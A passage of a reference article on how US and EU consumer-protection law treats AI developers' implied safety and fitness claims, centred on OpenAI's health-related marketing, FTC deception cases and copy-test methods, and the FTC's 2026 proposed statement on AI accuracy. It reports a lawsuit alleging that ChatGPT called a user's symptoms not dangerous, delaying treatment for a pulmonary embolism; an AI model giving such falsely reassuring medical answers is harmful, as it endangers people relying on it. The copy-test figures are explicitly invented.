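# Implied safety and fitness claims in AI developers' marketing

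## What AI developers say about their products and which rules apply

The public often takes more from AI companies' statements about their products than the companies put into words. An implied claim is a factual message that an audience takes from a communication even though the words do not state it. A fitness claim is a message that a product suits a particular use. A safety assurance is a message that a product, or a company's handling of its risks, is safe. Companies can make either kind expressly or by implication. US regulators have policed implied claims for decades, in advertisements for mouthwash, painkillers and tyres, and the same rules apply to chatbots.

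In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced a feature that lets Americans connect their medical records to ChatGPT, and reported that more than 300 million people ask the chatbot health-related questions every week. In its *Terms of Use* (2026), OpenAI tells those same people not to rely on the chatbot's output as a substitute for professional advice, and that they use it at their sole risk.

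Both statements can be true, since something 300 million people do can still be unwise. But a reader who sees the number first may well conclude that ChatGPT is a sensible place to take a health question, because so many people do it and OpenAI seems pleased that they do. OpenAI did not write that, and it did not hide its caveats. Late in the launch post, it concedes that ChatGPT can make mistakes and does not replace medical professionals, and its executives told a media briefing that the chatbot is not for diagnosis or treatment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. It is uncertain which of these messages a reader will remember.

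People act on such messages and sometimes come to serious harm. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block it* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a former Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in San Francisco the day before the launch. Winters alleges that ChatGPT described his dizziness and blood pressure swings as "not something dangerous", and that he put off treatment for about six weeks before a pulmonary embolism nearly killed him. His allegations concern the chatbot's answers rather than any advertisement, but a company's publicity can influence whether people think a chatbot is worth asking about a symptom.

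### Where developers speak

Paid advertising is only one of the places where the public hears from AI developers. OpenAI alone has used all of these:

- Paid advertisements: the company ran its first television commercial during the Super Bowl in February 2025.
- Launch posts, the announcements on a developer's own website. In the July post about health, OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol its "strongest model yet for health".
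- Demonstrations. The same post includes a picture of a phone on which ChatGPT recommends a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner, having taken account of the user's recent activity and a missed workout.
- Product names. An earlier version of the feature had the name ChatGPT Health, and in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) the company promised "support that people can trust" from a product "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".
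- Usage reports, which collect usage statistics: published figures on how many people use a product, or what they use it for. In OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), the company reported that more than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT with healthcare questions.
- Customer stories. That report includes one about a San Francisco tax professional who typed in her mother's symptoms and got a warning of a possible stroke. The mother went to hospital and has since regained 95% of the vision in the affected eye.
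- Executives' interviews and talks. Nate Gross, who leads the company's healthcare strategy, repeated the 40 million figure at an event of the OpenAI Forum.
- System cards, the technical documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model and what risks they found. In its card for GPT-4o, the model that Winters used, OpenAI rated the overall risk "medium". That rating covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and had nothing to do with the quality of medical advice. A casual reader could easily miss that.

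Facts often change as they pass through several of these channels. OpenAI gave its January report to a news outlet in advance, and Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) correctly described the 40 million as a global figure. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* wrongly described the 40 million as Americans. The journalist made the mistake, but the report's subtitle, "How Americans are navigating the system with ChatGPT", made it an easy one to make.

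Advertising law does not cover everything a company publishes. The US Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, limited its policy on advertisements disguised as other content to commercial speech (FTC, 2016). For the factors that decide what counts, it pointed to a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, which had paid to publish a piece about smoking and heart disease that read like commentary on science. The factors include whether the message refers to a particular product and its qualities, whether the company paid to place it, and whether it had a commercial motive. A launch post for a subscription product fits these factors well. A system card that researchers read, or a usage report that also proposes reforms to medical device regulation (as OpenAI's does), is harder to classify, and a developer could argue that the First Amendment protects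 it more strongly.

### Express claims, implied claims and omissions

The FTC's guidance for advertisers uses a mouthwash example to distinguish express claims from implied ones. "ABC Mouthwash prevents colds" is an express claim. Saying only that the mouthwash "kills the germs that cause colds" implies the same claim, because a reasonable consumer could draw that conclusion. The advertiser needs proof of both claims before the advertisement runs, a requirement lawyers call substantiation.

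AI companies also make express claims, which are easier cases because the meaning of the advertisement is clear. Laura Kim, a lawyer at the firm Covington, describes a 2025 case in which the FTC accused the company Workado of promoting its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent accurate" when independent testing had found a much lower rate. OpenAI's phrase "our strongest model yet for health" expressly compares the model with the company's earlier ones, and OpenAI cites test results to support that comparison. Those results don't show whether readers also take the phrase to mean that the model is strong enough to trust with their health.

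A company can also mislead by leaving something out. In its Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC (1983) defines a misleading omission as a failure to disclose qualifying information needed to keep a claim, practice or reasonable expectation from misleading people. Sellers need not disclose everything useful, because the duty to disclose depends on what they have already led people to believe. The agency's guidance gives the example of a company that advertises a set of books without mentioning that they are abridged.

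Under the 1983 statement, offering a product for sale implies that it is "fit for the purposes for which it is sold". Those purposes are obvious for a toaster or a tyre but less clear for a chatbot. A chatbot will respond to almost any question, and its maker may publicise uses that its own usage policy (the rules on how customers may use the model) restricts. OpenAI's policy, for instance, forbids "tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, without a licensed professional's involvement, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*.

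### The three-part test for deception

The FTC still applies the deception test from the 1983 statement. A company deceives when it makes a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices or conduct.

"Likely to mislead" is a fairly low standard, because the FTC does not have to show that the company actually fooled anyone. It considers the overall message people take from the whole communication, which lawyers call the net impression. If reasonable people understand an advertisement in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

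The reasonableness requirement protects advertisers from silly readings, such as the statement's example of believing that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. For the same reason, the FTC generally doesn't act against puffery, meaning vague or obviously exaggerated praise that people do not take as fact. But a reading can be reasonable even if only a significant minority of consumers share it. If a company directs its message at a particular group, the FTC judges it from that group's position. The FTC's example is the terminally ill, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. A post aimed at people managing an illness might call for similar treatment.

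The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it presumes the same of implied claims that significantly involve health or safety. So in a dispute about a chatbot and medical questions, the parties would probably argue mostly about what message people took from the publicity and whether that message was false.

A marketing team can break the law even if it believes every word it writes, because intent to deceive is not part of the test. But intent can help the FTC prove its case. If the agency shows that a company meant to convey an implied claim, it presumes that consumers who took the ad that way were reasonable and infers that the claim was material. Investigators therefore have a reason to read a company's internal marketing documents.

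### Who enforces the rules

At the federal level, the FTC is mainly responsible for policing these claims. In the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, Congress directs the agency to prevent "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", with exceptions for banks, airlines and a few other industries that have their own regulators, but not for AI developers. The FTC can order a company to stop making a claim, seek refunds, and require corrective advertising. A company that breaks such an order risks a fine, which the agency's guidance puts at $53,088 per day per advertisement. None of this requires a special AI statute. In a September 2024 statement quoted by Kim, Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman the following January, said that the agency should for now enforce existing law against conduct that involves AI "no differently than when it does not".

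All fifty states have statutes similar to the FTC Act, which typically allow the state attorney general to seek injunctions and civil penalties (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, *Algorithmic UDAP*, 2025). Some states have sued OpenAI under these laws over its safety assurances. A few have also written rules specific to AI. California's AB 489, for example, has barred AI wording that falsely suggests a medical licence since January 2026 (Baker Donelson, *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*).

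Private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, but they can under nearly all of the state statutes, and Winters has included a claim under California's unfair competition law. The usefulness of this right varies widely by state. Gillis and colleagues report that five states do not let winning plaintiffs recover their lawyers' fees, that two make losing plaintiffs pay the other side's, and that Mississippi has added so many restrictions that the right barely exists. Contracts also limit private suits. OpenAI's terms rule out class actions and require most disputes to go to individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening an account. State attorneys general never agreed to those terms, which is one reason their lawsuits matter so much here.

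Competitors can sue over deceptive advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal trademark and false advertising statute that consumers cannot use. They can also complain, at lower cost, to the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulator, which investigates claims in national advertising but relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Rival AI developers have the expertise to scrutinise each other's benchmark comparisons and a commercial reason to do so. They have less reason to challenge a practice they share, such as publicising how many people ask their products about their health.

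In the European Union, national consumer authorities enforce the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which forbids practices likely to deceive the "average consumer". *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) quotes a description of this consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A true statement can still break the rule if its overall presentation deceives. The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains a similar prohibition, and it lets the Competition and Markets Authority itself fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. OpenAI left the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area out of the January launch of ChatGPT Health.

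Under additional rules for drugs and medical devices, a seller's promotion helps establish a product's intended use and therefore whether the seller needs a regulator's permission to market it.

### Warranties

A buyer may also have a contract claim for breach of warranty. An express warranty arises when a seller states a fact or makes a promise about the goods that becomes part of the bargain. An implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose can arise without any such statement, when the seller has reason to know what the buyer wants the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose something suitable.

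Unlike warranty law, deception law protects the public at large, including people who never bought anything, and a company cannot opt out of it by contract. Sellers can usually disclaim implied warranties, and OpenAI's terms do so in capital letters, including the warranty of "fitness for a particular purpose". The warranty rules were also written for physical goods, and courts have disagreed about how far they extend to software. A person who uses a chatbot for free would find it especially hard to rely on them.

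## How regulators find an implied claim in an advertisement

Before the FTC can show that an implied claim is false, it has to show that the advertiser made the claim. Advertisers fight hard on this point because their actual words may all be true. The agency generally identifies the audience first, then considers the communication as a whole, and then asks whether the implied claim is reasonably clear from the communication itself. If it isn't, the agency looks for outside evidence of what people understood.

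### The audience and the whole communication

The same words can mean different things to different readers, so the FTC judges an advertisement by how its intended audience would understand it. For example, under the 1983 statement, the FTC judges a prescription drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know. The same principle should apply to a system card. A safety researcher knows that OpenAI's "medium" risk rating for GPT-4o had nothing to do with medical advice. If a company printed such a rating in a consumer advertisement, beside a picture of someone asking about chest pain, the FTC would judge it by what ordinary users thought it meant.

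The agency then looks for the net impression, which depends on pictures, product names and fine print as well as sentences. In 1984 it ruled against Thompson Medical, which sold a rub for arthritis pain called Aspercreme. The commercials invited viewers to imagine the strong relief of aspirin right where they hurt, and showed aspirin tablets, but the rub contained no aspirin. The commissioners considered the name, the tablets and the wording together and found that Thompson had led people to think the rub contained aspirin, even though the wording could be read literally as only comparing the relief. They ordered the company to disclose that the rub contained no aspirin, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1986.

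In the same decision, the Commission explained when it needs outside evidence. Implied claims range from almost as plain as an express statement to barely noticeable. If the commissioners can conclude with confidence, from how the parts of an advertisement work together, that people could reasonably take a claim from it, they need nothing more. Lawyers call this facial analysis. Otherwise, the commissioners need extrinsic evidence, meaning evidence from outside the advertisement of what people understood it to say. They prefer a sound consumer survey, but will also consider marketing experts' opinions if research supports them.

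### Kraft and the five ounces of milk

In the mid-1980s Kraft was losing sales to cheaper imitation cheese slices, and it responded with advertisements about the milk in its own slices. In one television commercial, a mother thinks about saving money on cheese, looks at her small daughter, and decides against it. She says imitation slices use hardly any milk, while Kraft has five ounces per slice, so her daughter's little bones get the calcium they need to grow. On screen, milk fills a glass to the five-ounce mark. In another commercial, children pose for a class photograph while an announcer warns that half of American schoolchildren don't get the recommended amount of calcium.

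Kraft did use five ounces of milk for each slice. But about 30% of the calcium was lost in processing, and most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Kraft's did. The FTC found that Kraft had implied, without stating, that a slice has as much calcium as five ounces of milk and, in the commercial with the mother, that Kraft's slices have more calcium than most imitations. Much of the implication comes from the word "so", which presents a fact about ingredients as a reason to expect strong bones. For part of the campaign Kraft showed the correct figure of 70% in small print on the screen, but the Commission thought viewers would easily overlook it.

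Kraft appealed, arguing that the FTC should have had survey evidence before finding an implied claim, partly because the First Amendment protects truthful advertising. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Chicago disagreed, holding that the Commission may rely on its own reasoned reading as long as the implied claim is "reasonably clear from the face" of the advertisement. Lawyers still use that phrase to separate the claims the FTC can find on its own reading from those that need extrinsic evidence. Sayyed (2026), who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, writes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the FTC must produce such evidence when a claim is not reasonably clear, and that it has followed this framework from Thompson Medical through ECM BioFilms.

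### When the claim is not clear on its face

ECM BioFilms sold manufacturers an additive that it said made ordinary plastic biodegradable, and the manufacturers repeated the word "biodegradable" to shoppers. The word doesn't indicate how long the process takes, but the FTC's lawyers alleged that shoppers expected the plastic to break down completely, even in a landfill, within a fairly short time after they threw it away. The word alone couldn't establish that expectation with any confidence, so the case depended on consumer surveys.

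Despite the surveys, the administrative judge who first heard the case was not persuaded that ECM had made this implied claim. In 2015 the commissioners reviewed the evidence and disagreed, finding that a significant minority of reasonable consumers would expect the plastic to break down within five years. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented on that point. A federal appeals court sided with the majority in 2017 and, in a phrase that Sayyed quotes, called consumer surveys "a valid form of extrinsic evidence". The design of a survey matters so much because experienced people can disagree about what the same answers show consumers believe.

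### How a copy test works

A copy test is an experiment on an advertisement. Researchers recruit people who might buy the product and randomly divide them into two groups. The test group sees the challenged advertisement, and the control group sees either a version without the elements that supposedly convey the claim or a different advertisement for the same product. Both groups then answer the same questions.

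Interviewers usually begin with open questions, such as "What did the advertisement tell you about the product?" Answers in people's own words are good evidence because nobody prompted them, but people tend to mention only one or two main points, so open questions miss a lot. Interviewers therefore go on to closed questions, which ask whether the advertisement suggested a particular claim and let people answer yes, no or not sure. Closed questions find more of the claims people took from the advertisement, but they also suggest claims that people hadn't thought of, and some people agree with whatever an interviewer reads out.

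The control group corrects for this. Its members hear the same leading questions and have the same prior beliefs about the product, so the share who report the claim reflects guessing, agreeableness and those beliefs. Researchers subtract that share from the test group's to get the net takeaway, an estimate of how many people got the claim from the challenged parts of the advertisement.

In an invented example, a company called Larkfield sells a general-purpose chatbot. In its commercial, a father sits in his kitchen at two in the morning with a feverish child. He types a question into his phone, reads the reply, relaxes, and carries the child back to bed. A voice says, "Larkfield. For the questions that can't wait." The FTC suspects an implied claim that people can rely on Larkfield to decide whether a sick child needs a doctor. Researchers show the commercial to 200 parents and a control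 version to another 200. The control has the same father, kitchen and slogan, but the child is well and the father asks the chatbot for a bedtime story.

| What parents reported (invented figures) | Test group | Control group | Net takeaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question: volunteered that you can rely on Larkfield when a child is ill | 19% | 2% | 17 points |
| Closed question: the commercial suggests you can rely on Larkfield to decide whether a child needs a doctor | 52% | 23% | 29 points |
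| Closed question on a claim absent from both versions: a doctor checks every answer | 14% | 12% | 2 points |

Subtracting the control group's 23 percent from the test group's 52 percent gives 29 points, a fairer estimate of how many parents took the claim from the commercial. Without the control group, an FTC lawyer might tell a judge that half of all parents did. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the 29-point difference is about nine points either way, so the true figure probably lies between 20 and 38. As a check on the method, the last row shows that only slightly more parents in the test group than in the control group agreed with a claim nobody had made, so the test group wasn't just saying yes to everything.

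Lawyers on both sides argue about the control ad, because a poor one can hide a real effect. Suppose Larkfield's own expert had used a control that kept the feverish child and cut only the slogan. Most of the implied message would remain, perhaps 45% of the control group would report it, and the net takeaway would fall to 7 points. Larkfield could then say that its commercial had misled almost nobody, even though the expert had measured only the slogan's effect.

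Neither Congress nor the FTC has set a minimum percentage of consumers who must be misled for an advertisement to be deceptive. The 1983 statement refers only to a significant minority. Lawyers often cite a figure from a case about Firestone's advertisements for "the Safe Tire". A survey found that about 15% of tyre buyers took the phrase to mean that every Firestone tyre was absolutely safe or free of defects. In 1973 the appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of the public. The survey result was apparently a raw figure, with no control group's result subtracted, so it isn't quite comparable with a modern net takeaway.

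Courts have used similar numbers in Lanham Act suits between competitors. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated 7.5% as too low in 1994 and accepted 15% in 2002, in a dispute over the antacid Mylanta Night Time Strength. On these precedents, a net result in the high teens or above should usually be enough for the FTC, and relying on anything below 10% would be risky. Larkfield would be vulnerable to an FTC case on either question.

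### Puffery

The FTC leaves some puffery alone, as in its 1963 Kirchner decision about a thin swimming aid worn under a bathing suit. The seller had called it "invisible", and the Commission saw no need to protect the rare customer who took the word literally.

One useful test is whether anyone could prove the statement false. No experiment could show that a chatbot is not "your new thinking partner," but measurements could disprove "our most accurate model," so the company needs evidence for that slogan. The FTC also reads a slogan in the context of the whole advertisement. If "an expert in your pocket" appears above a photograph of a rash and an answer that names the skin condition, a reader would probably take "expert" to mean a medical expert. An advertiser therefore can't always defend the whole advertisement by pointing to its vaguest phrase.

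### Materiality

The FTC seldom has trouble showing that a claim is material. It presumes materiality for express claims, intended claims, and claims about health, safety or other central characteristics of a product, such as its performance or whether it works at all. People buy a painkiller to stop pain, so a statement about whether it does almost certainly matters to their choice, and proving this in every case would waste time.

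A company can try to rebut the presumption, as Kraft did. It argued that the difference between 70% and 100% of the calcium in five ounces of milk was too small to influence shoppers. The court rejected this argument, partly because 71% of respondents in a survey rated calcium as extremely or very important in their decision to buy the slices.

Implied claims outside these categories get no presumption of materiality. Sayyed cites a note in the 1983 statement in which the FTC promised to take "special caution" over materiality in such cases. A message about the quality of a chatbot's medical answers clearly falls within the presumption, while one about its wit probably doesn't.

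### The proposed statement of July 2026

In all these cases the FTC started from one company's advertising. In July 2026 it applied the same ideas to a whole industry when it announced a 2–0 vote to seek comments on a policy statement about AI companies that steer their systems towards undisclosed ideological goals (FTC, 2026). President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to explain how federal law applies when states require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models".

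According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the Commission starts with the companies' marketing, citing Anthropic's description of its chatbot Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and comparable language from OpenAI. Sayyed lists other phrases the Commission quotes, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". The Commission concludes from this material that AI companies have told the public, expressly and by implication, that their systems aim at "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints".

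Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the Commission also thinks people expect accurate and objective answers partly because companies sell AI systems as tools for solving problems and providing information. To show how much people depend on the answers, the Commission cites a Forbes column reporting that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking.

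Under the ordinary deception test, a company misleads people if they reasonably expect its system to aim for the best answer and it has secretly trained the system to put some other goal first. The company's motive doesn't matter, even if it was trying to obey a state law. The Commission's example is a developer who trains a model to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts. The Commission also thinks Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act could push companies to distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for discrimination. It argues that federal law overrides such a statute where the two conflict. A company can avoid liability for deception by telling users about its other goals prominently enough to change what they expect.

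Ordinary mistakes fall outside the theory. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that hallucinations, the false statements that models produce with apparent confidence, come from limits of technology and resources, not from design. This fits the wording of the implied claim, which concerns what the company is trying to achieve within those limits. It also makes the proposal narrower than its title suggests. The proposal would not help someone who followed an unintentionally wrong answer about a drug dose. That person would have to show that the company's publicity implied the answers were reliable, which is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

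### Objections to the proposal

Sayyed agrees with much of the proposal, including that AI companies have no exemption from the FTC Act, that motive is irrelevant, and that the carve-out for hallucinations is sensible. His main complaint is that the Commission assumed the implied claim it needed to find. It took marketing from several companies, written in different words for different products, and derived a single promise that supposedly binds the whole industry. Under Kraft, he argues, it could do this without surveys only if the promise were reasonably clear on the face of the material, and he doesn't think it is. He considers many of the phrases puffery. The Commission itself acknowledges that AI systems only purport to "strive for, rather than guarantee" complete accuracy.

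Sayyed is just as doubtful about the 90% figure. It may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they think the company trained the system to do. A person who never checks an answer may still expect the chatbot to balance accuracy against safety, legality and good manners. The Commission concedes that AI systems often pursue several goals at once and that this will often match what consumers expect. Sayyed thinks it must therefore explain which undisclosed goals are deceptive, and that it hasn't. The Commission exempts safety refusals, for instance, although these also steer users away from what they wanted. He would limit the theory to things that can be checked, such as whether a system consulted the sources it claimed to.

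In its 1983 statement, the FTC promised to look closely before bringing a case over goods that are cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate, since dissatisfied customers will punish a dishonest seller anyway. Sayyed also argues that the proposal ignores this, and that many chatbots are cheap, often used and easy to compare. His argument seems right for some uses and wrong for others, as he partly admits. Most people can tell whether a chatbot has written a decent email, but few would notice if it subtly slanted an account of a medical controversy.

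Three advocacy groups that usually favour tough consumer protection reach similar conclusions. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) point out that the Commission cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data, though it reminds companies in the same document that they must substantiate their own claims. They also argue that a "truth-seeking" companion that gives "unfiltered" answers and an assistant trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure" are different offers that customers can choose between. They see the marketing as evidence that people have been told about the differences.

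Their deeper objection is to the remedy. In an ordinary case, the FTC tells a company to stop making a false claim. Here, they argue, a company would have to rebuild its product to match the Commission's reading of its slogans or publish a disclaimer about its own ideology. They also argue that the company would have no neutral version to return to, because developers can't turn a raw language model into a useful assistant without choosing which answers to reward. They ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers, which also tell the public that they aim at the truth.

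TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, also objects that the draft doesn't explain how the First Amendment could permit this use of the deception power. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, recalls the FTC's unpopular attempt in 1978 to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, and complains that the agency does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. The International Center for Law & Economics reviewed the representations that major AI providers make and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the agency to withdraw the proposal.

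### The best reply available to the FTC

The FTC could avoid many objections by alleging a narrower implied claim. If a company describes its chatbot as accurate or truth-seeking, nearly everyone will assume that the company hasn't secretly trained it to give answers the company knows are false. The commissioners could probably find that message in the marketing itself, as they did with Kraft, and a survey would add little. They would judge each company separately, so differences between slogans wouldn't matter. They would still consider vague phrases as part of the context.

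The agency has won a case over less explicit advertising. Telebrands advertised a $10 electronic belt called Ab Force by mentioning other companies' infomercials for such belts and showing people with firm stomachs. The ads never said outright that the belt would make anyone thinner, but the Commission found that they implied it. A copy test supported the finding, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2006.

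The FTC can also rely on the presumption in the 1983 statement that a seller implies a product is fit for its purpose merely by offering it. Sayyed accepts that the agency may sometimes presume what consumers believe in cases about omissions. He also accepts that performance claims are presumed material, and whether a chatbot is honestly trying to answer the question is surely part of its performance.

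This narrower version would catch a company that advertises accuracy while training its model to misstate facts. It is much weaker against a company that adjusts a hiring tool to avoid discriminating, or tunes a chatbot's tone on a divisive political question, because there may be no single accurate output in those cases and nobody has shown what users expect. Sayyed suggests the FTC could find out by ordering companies to hand over information.

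However, many people may already believe that chatbots try to be accurate. In a copy test, the control group would then hold the belief as strongly as the test group, and the net takeaway could be close to zero. The FTC would have shown that the belief exists, but not that the advertisement created it.

The regulator would then have to argue that the company deceived people by keeping quiet. That argument failed in the 1984 International Harvester case, which concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel at the driver. The Commission decided that the company's silence was not deceptive, because accidents were so rare that the tractors were still reasonably fit for use. But it held that the failure to warn was unfair, a finding that requires proof of substantial injury. The 2026 proposal takes no position on unfairness.

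The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August 2026, and it is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version. Adoption would have limited legal effect. A policy statement creates no new legal duties, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges interpret statutes such as the FTC Act without deferring to the agency's view. The FTC would still have to prove in each case what the company conveyed to its customers.

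## When usage statistics imply that a use is safe or suitable

A usage statistic counts people and, unlike a claim that a chatbot is accurate, does not describe quality. Any impression that those people are acting sensibly must come from how the company presents the number or from what readers already believe. OpenAI's report *AI as a Healthcare Ally* is a good test case because it combines a very large usage figure with several stories of patients who did well and a list of requests to regulators. Two days after publishing it, OpenAI opened a waiting list for a health product.

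### The January 2026 report

In the report, published on 5 January 2026, OpenAI counted 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day and about 200 million who do so at least once a week, a quarter of ChatGPT's regular users at the time. More than 5% of all messages were about healthcare. Forty million people a day comes to 280 million person-days a week, or 1.4 for each of the 200 million people, so the average person who asks ChatGPT about health does so on only one or two days a week.

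Most of the remaining figures are about the United States. Users send between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance. Seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which OpenAI defines as 8am to 5pm. People in "hospital deserts", more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, send over 580,000 messages a week. OpenAI presents these figures as Americans finding their way through a bad healthcare system, and it gives a lot of space to bills and insurance. Yet the insurance messages are at most about 0.1% of the "billions" of health messages it counts worldwide each week. The share among Americans must be higher, but probably not by enough to make insurance a typical topic.

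OpenAI says that it analysed anonymised messages, but not how it decided which ones were about healthcare. It is unclear whether a runner asking about a sore knee, a nurse checking a dose or a student writing a biology essay would count. Two of its figures also don't fit together. The table of messages from hospital deserts, which OpenAI labels as covering a sample month, adds up to about 555,000 across all states, less than the 580,000 it gives for an average week. The table may cover a week and be mislabelled, which would be harmless, but outsiders can't check.

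Other figures come from a survey that press accounts describe differently. TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day* describes 1,042 US adults who had used AI for healthcare in the previous three months, of whom 55% had used it to check or explore symptoms and 44% to learn about treatments. Axios describes a survey of ChatGPT users, run with a tool called Knit. OpenAI also reports that three in five American adults had recently used AI for their health. If the people surveyed were all ChatGPT users, that figure would be a poor guide to adults in general. Gizmodo's *More Than 40 Million People Use ChatGPT Daily for Healthcare Advice* attributes the symptom-checking figure to message data, and so presents survey answers as a measurement of what ChatGPT's users do.

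None of these numbers measures whether the answers were good. In the text of the report, OpenAI gives no error rate and no estimate of how often people delayed or avoided treatment after asking. The closest it comes is saying that reliability improves when users supply context, such as clinical instructions or insurance documents.

The patient stories fill some of that gap. One is about Ayrin Santoso, the tax professional whose mother went to hospital after ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke. Another is about Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease whose insurer refused to pay for a therapy his clinician had recommended. ChatGPT helped him write a review of the medical literature, and he won his appeal through arbitration. It later flagged kidney risks and possible interactions in his medication list. A family doctor in a small Montana town describes software built on OpenAI's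 models that drafts her visit notes. Each story ends well. Axios noted that OpenAI was at the time facing several lawsuits from people who said family members had harmed or killed themselves after using ChatGPT.

OpenAI then asks governments to open up publicly funded medical data, build laboratories, and help workers move into new healthcare jobs. It also asks the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, for a clearer route to market for AI devices that consumers would use themselves. OpenAI worries that the agency might demand performance data for every disease such a device could encounter, which the company calls "neither feasible nor necessary for safe and effective use". The usage figures help its request, because a regulator who learns that 40 million people a day already ask a chatbot about their health will feel some pressure to accommodate them.

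The report contains no sign-up link and doesn't mention a coming product. But on 7 January, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, said that over 230 million people a week already asked health and wellness questions, and invited readers to join a waiting list. The weekly figure was 30 million higher than the one given two days earlier, presumably because "health and wellness" is a broader category than "healthcare". The company has kept using such figures in product announcements. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published in June, cites the 230 million figure just before claiming a "substantial step forward in health".

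### How journalists read the report

News articles are some evidence of what people took from the report, although journalists are not a random sample of consumers and headline writers favor dramatic wording. The headline *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor* (Bove, 2026) attributes to OpenAI a recommendation that appears nowhere in the report. TechRadar's writer took the main message to be that millions of people already use AI as part of their health routine, then asked whether readers trust ChatGPT enough to take the risk. Gizmodo read the report mainly as a submission to the FDA and told readers that nobody should use a chatbot to diagnose themselves.

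The three journalists read the same document differently, as a recommendation, evidence of a social trend and a piece of lobbying. An FTC lawyer could quote Bove's headline, and OpenAI's lawyer could quote Gizmodo. Neither quotation would settle much without a copy test, and even a copy test might show little, because many readers were already inclined to trust the product. Bove cites a University of Pennsylvania survey in which more than 60% of Americans called AI-generated health information at least somewhat reliable.

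### Four steps from a number to a recommendation

The scale below is this reference's own analysis, and no court or regulator has adopted it. Each row adds something to the row above.

| What the company publishes | Example from OpenAI | What a reader can fairly take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Total users | 800 million people use ChatGPT regularly | The product is popular |
| Users by purpose | 40 million people a day ask it about healthcare | Many people think it worth asking |
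| Users by purpose, with success stories | The January report | The product works for this purpose, and such results are normal |
| All of these, with an invitation to use the product that way | The July 2026 launch post | The company recommends the product for this purpose |

An implied fitness claim plausibly begins when the company adds success stories to its usage statistics. A count of users by purpose is ambiguous and doesn't imply much by itself. If a medical association announced that 40 million people a day were asking a chatbot about their health, most readers would take it as a warning. Winters's lawyers similarly use OpenAI's figures in Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026) to show how many people are at risk, although they write that "hundreds of millions" consult ChatGPT daily about health when OpenAI gave that figure for a week.

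The words around a usage statistic can imply that a use is safe or suitable, even without an accompanying story. "Forty million people trust ChatGPT with their health" would be a fitness claim, or very close to one. OpenAI's own terms, "turn to" and "ally", also suggest fitness, though less strongly. "Ally" implies that the product is reliable.

Adding a user's story gives readers a reason to think the people counted in the statistic might be right to use ChatGPT. Santoso had a frightening decision to make, ChatGPT gave her good advice, and her mother kept most of her sight. Beside the 40 million, Santoso looks like a typical user whom OpenAI happened to interview. Her story also shows that the implied claim is about deciding from a description of symptoms whether somebody needs urgent care, which is one of the most dangerous things a person could ask a chatbot to do.

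An invitation makes the seller's purpose plain, but it doesn't make every implied claim broader. In the July launch post, OpenAI gave the 300 million figure, told readers how to get started, and quoted a user called Blake, who had used ChatGPT to turn a scattered medical history into a timeline and to write summaries for a physical therapist. That use is modest, and so is the implied claim. The January report had a much riskier story but no invitation. Someone who read it on the Monday and joined the waiting list on the Wednesday would have seen everything in the bottom row of the table, but in two documents. It's uncertain whether the FTC could treat the two as one communication. Its case would be stronger if it showed that many of the same people saw both, or that OpenAI planned them together.

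### What a testimonial implies about typical results

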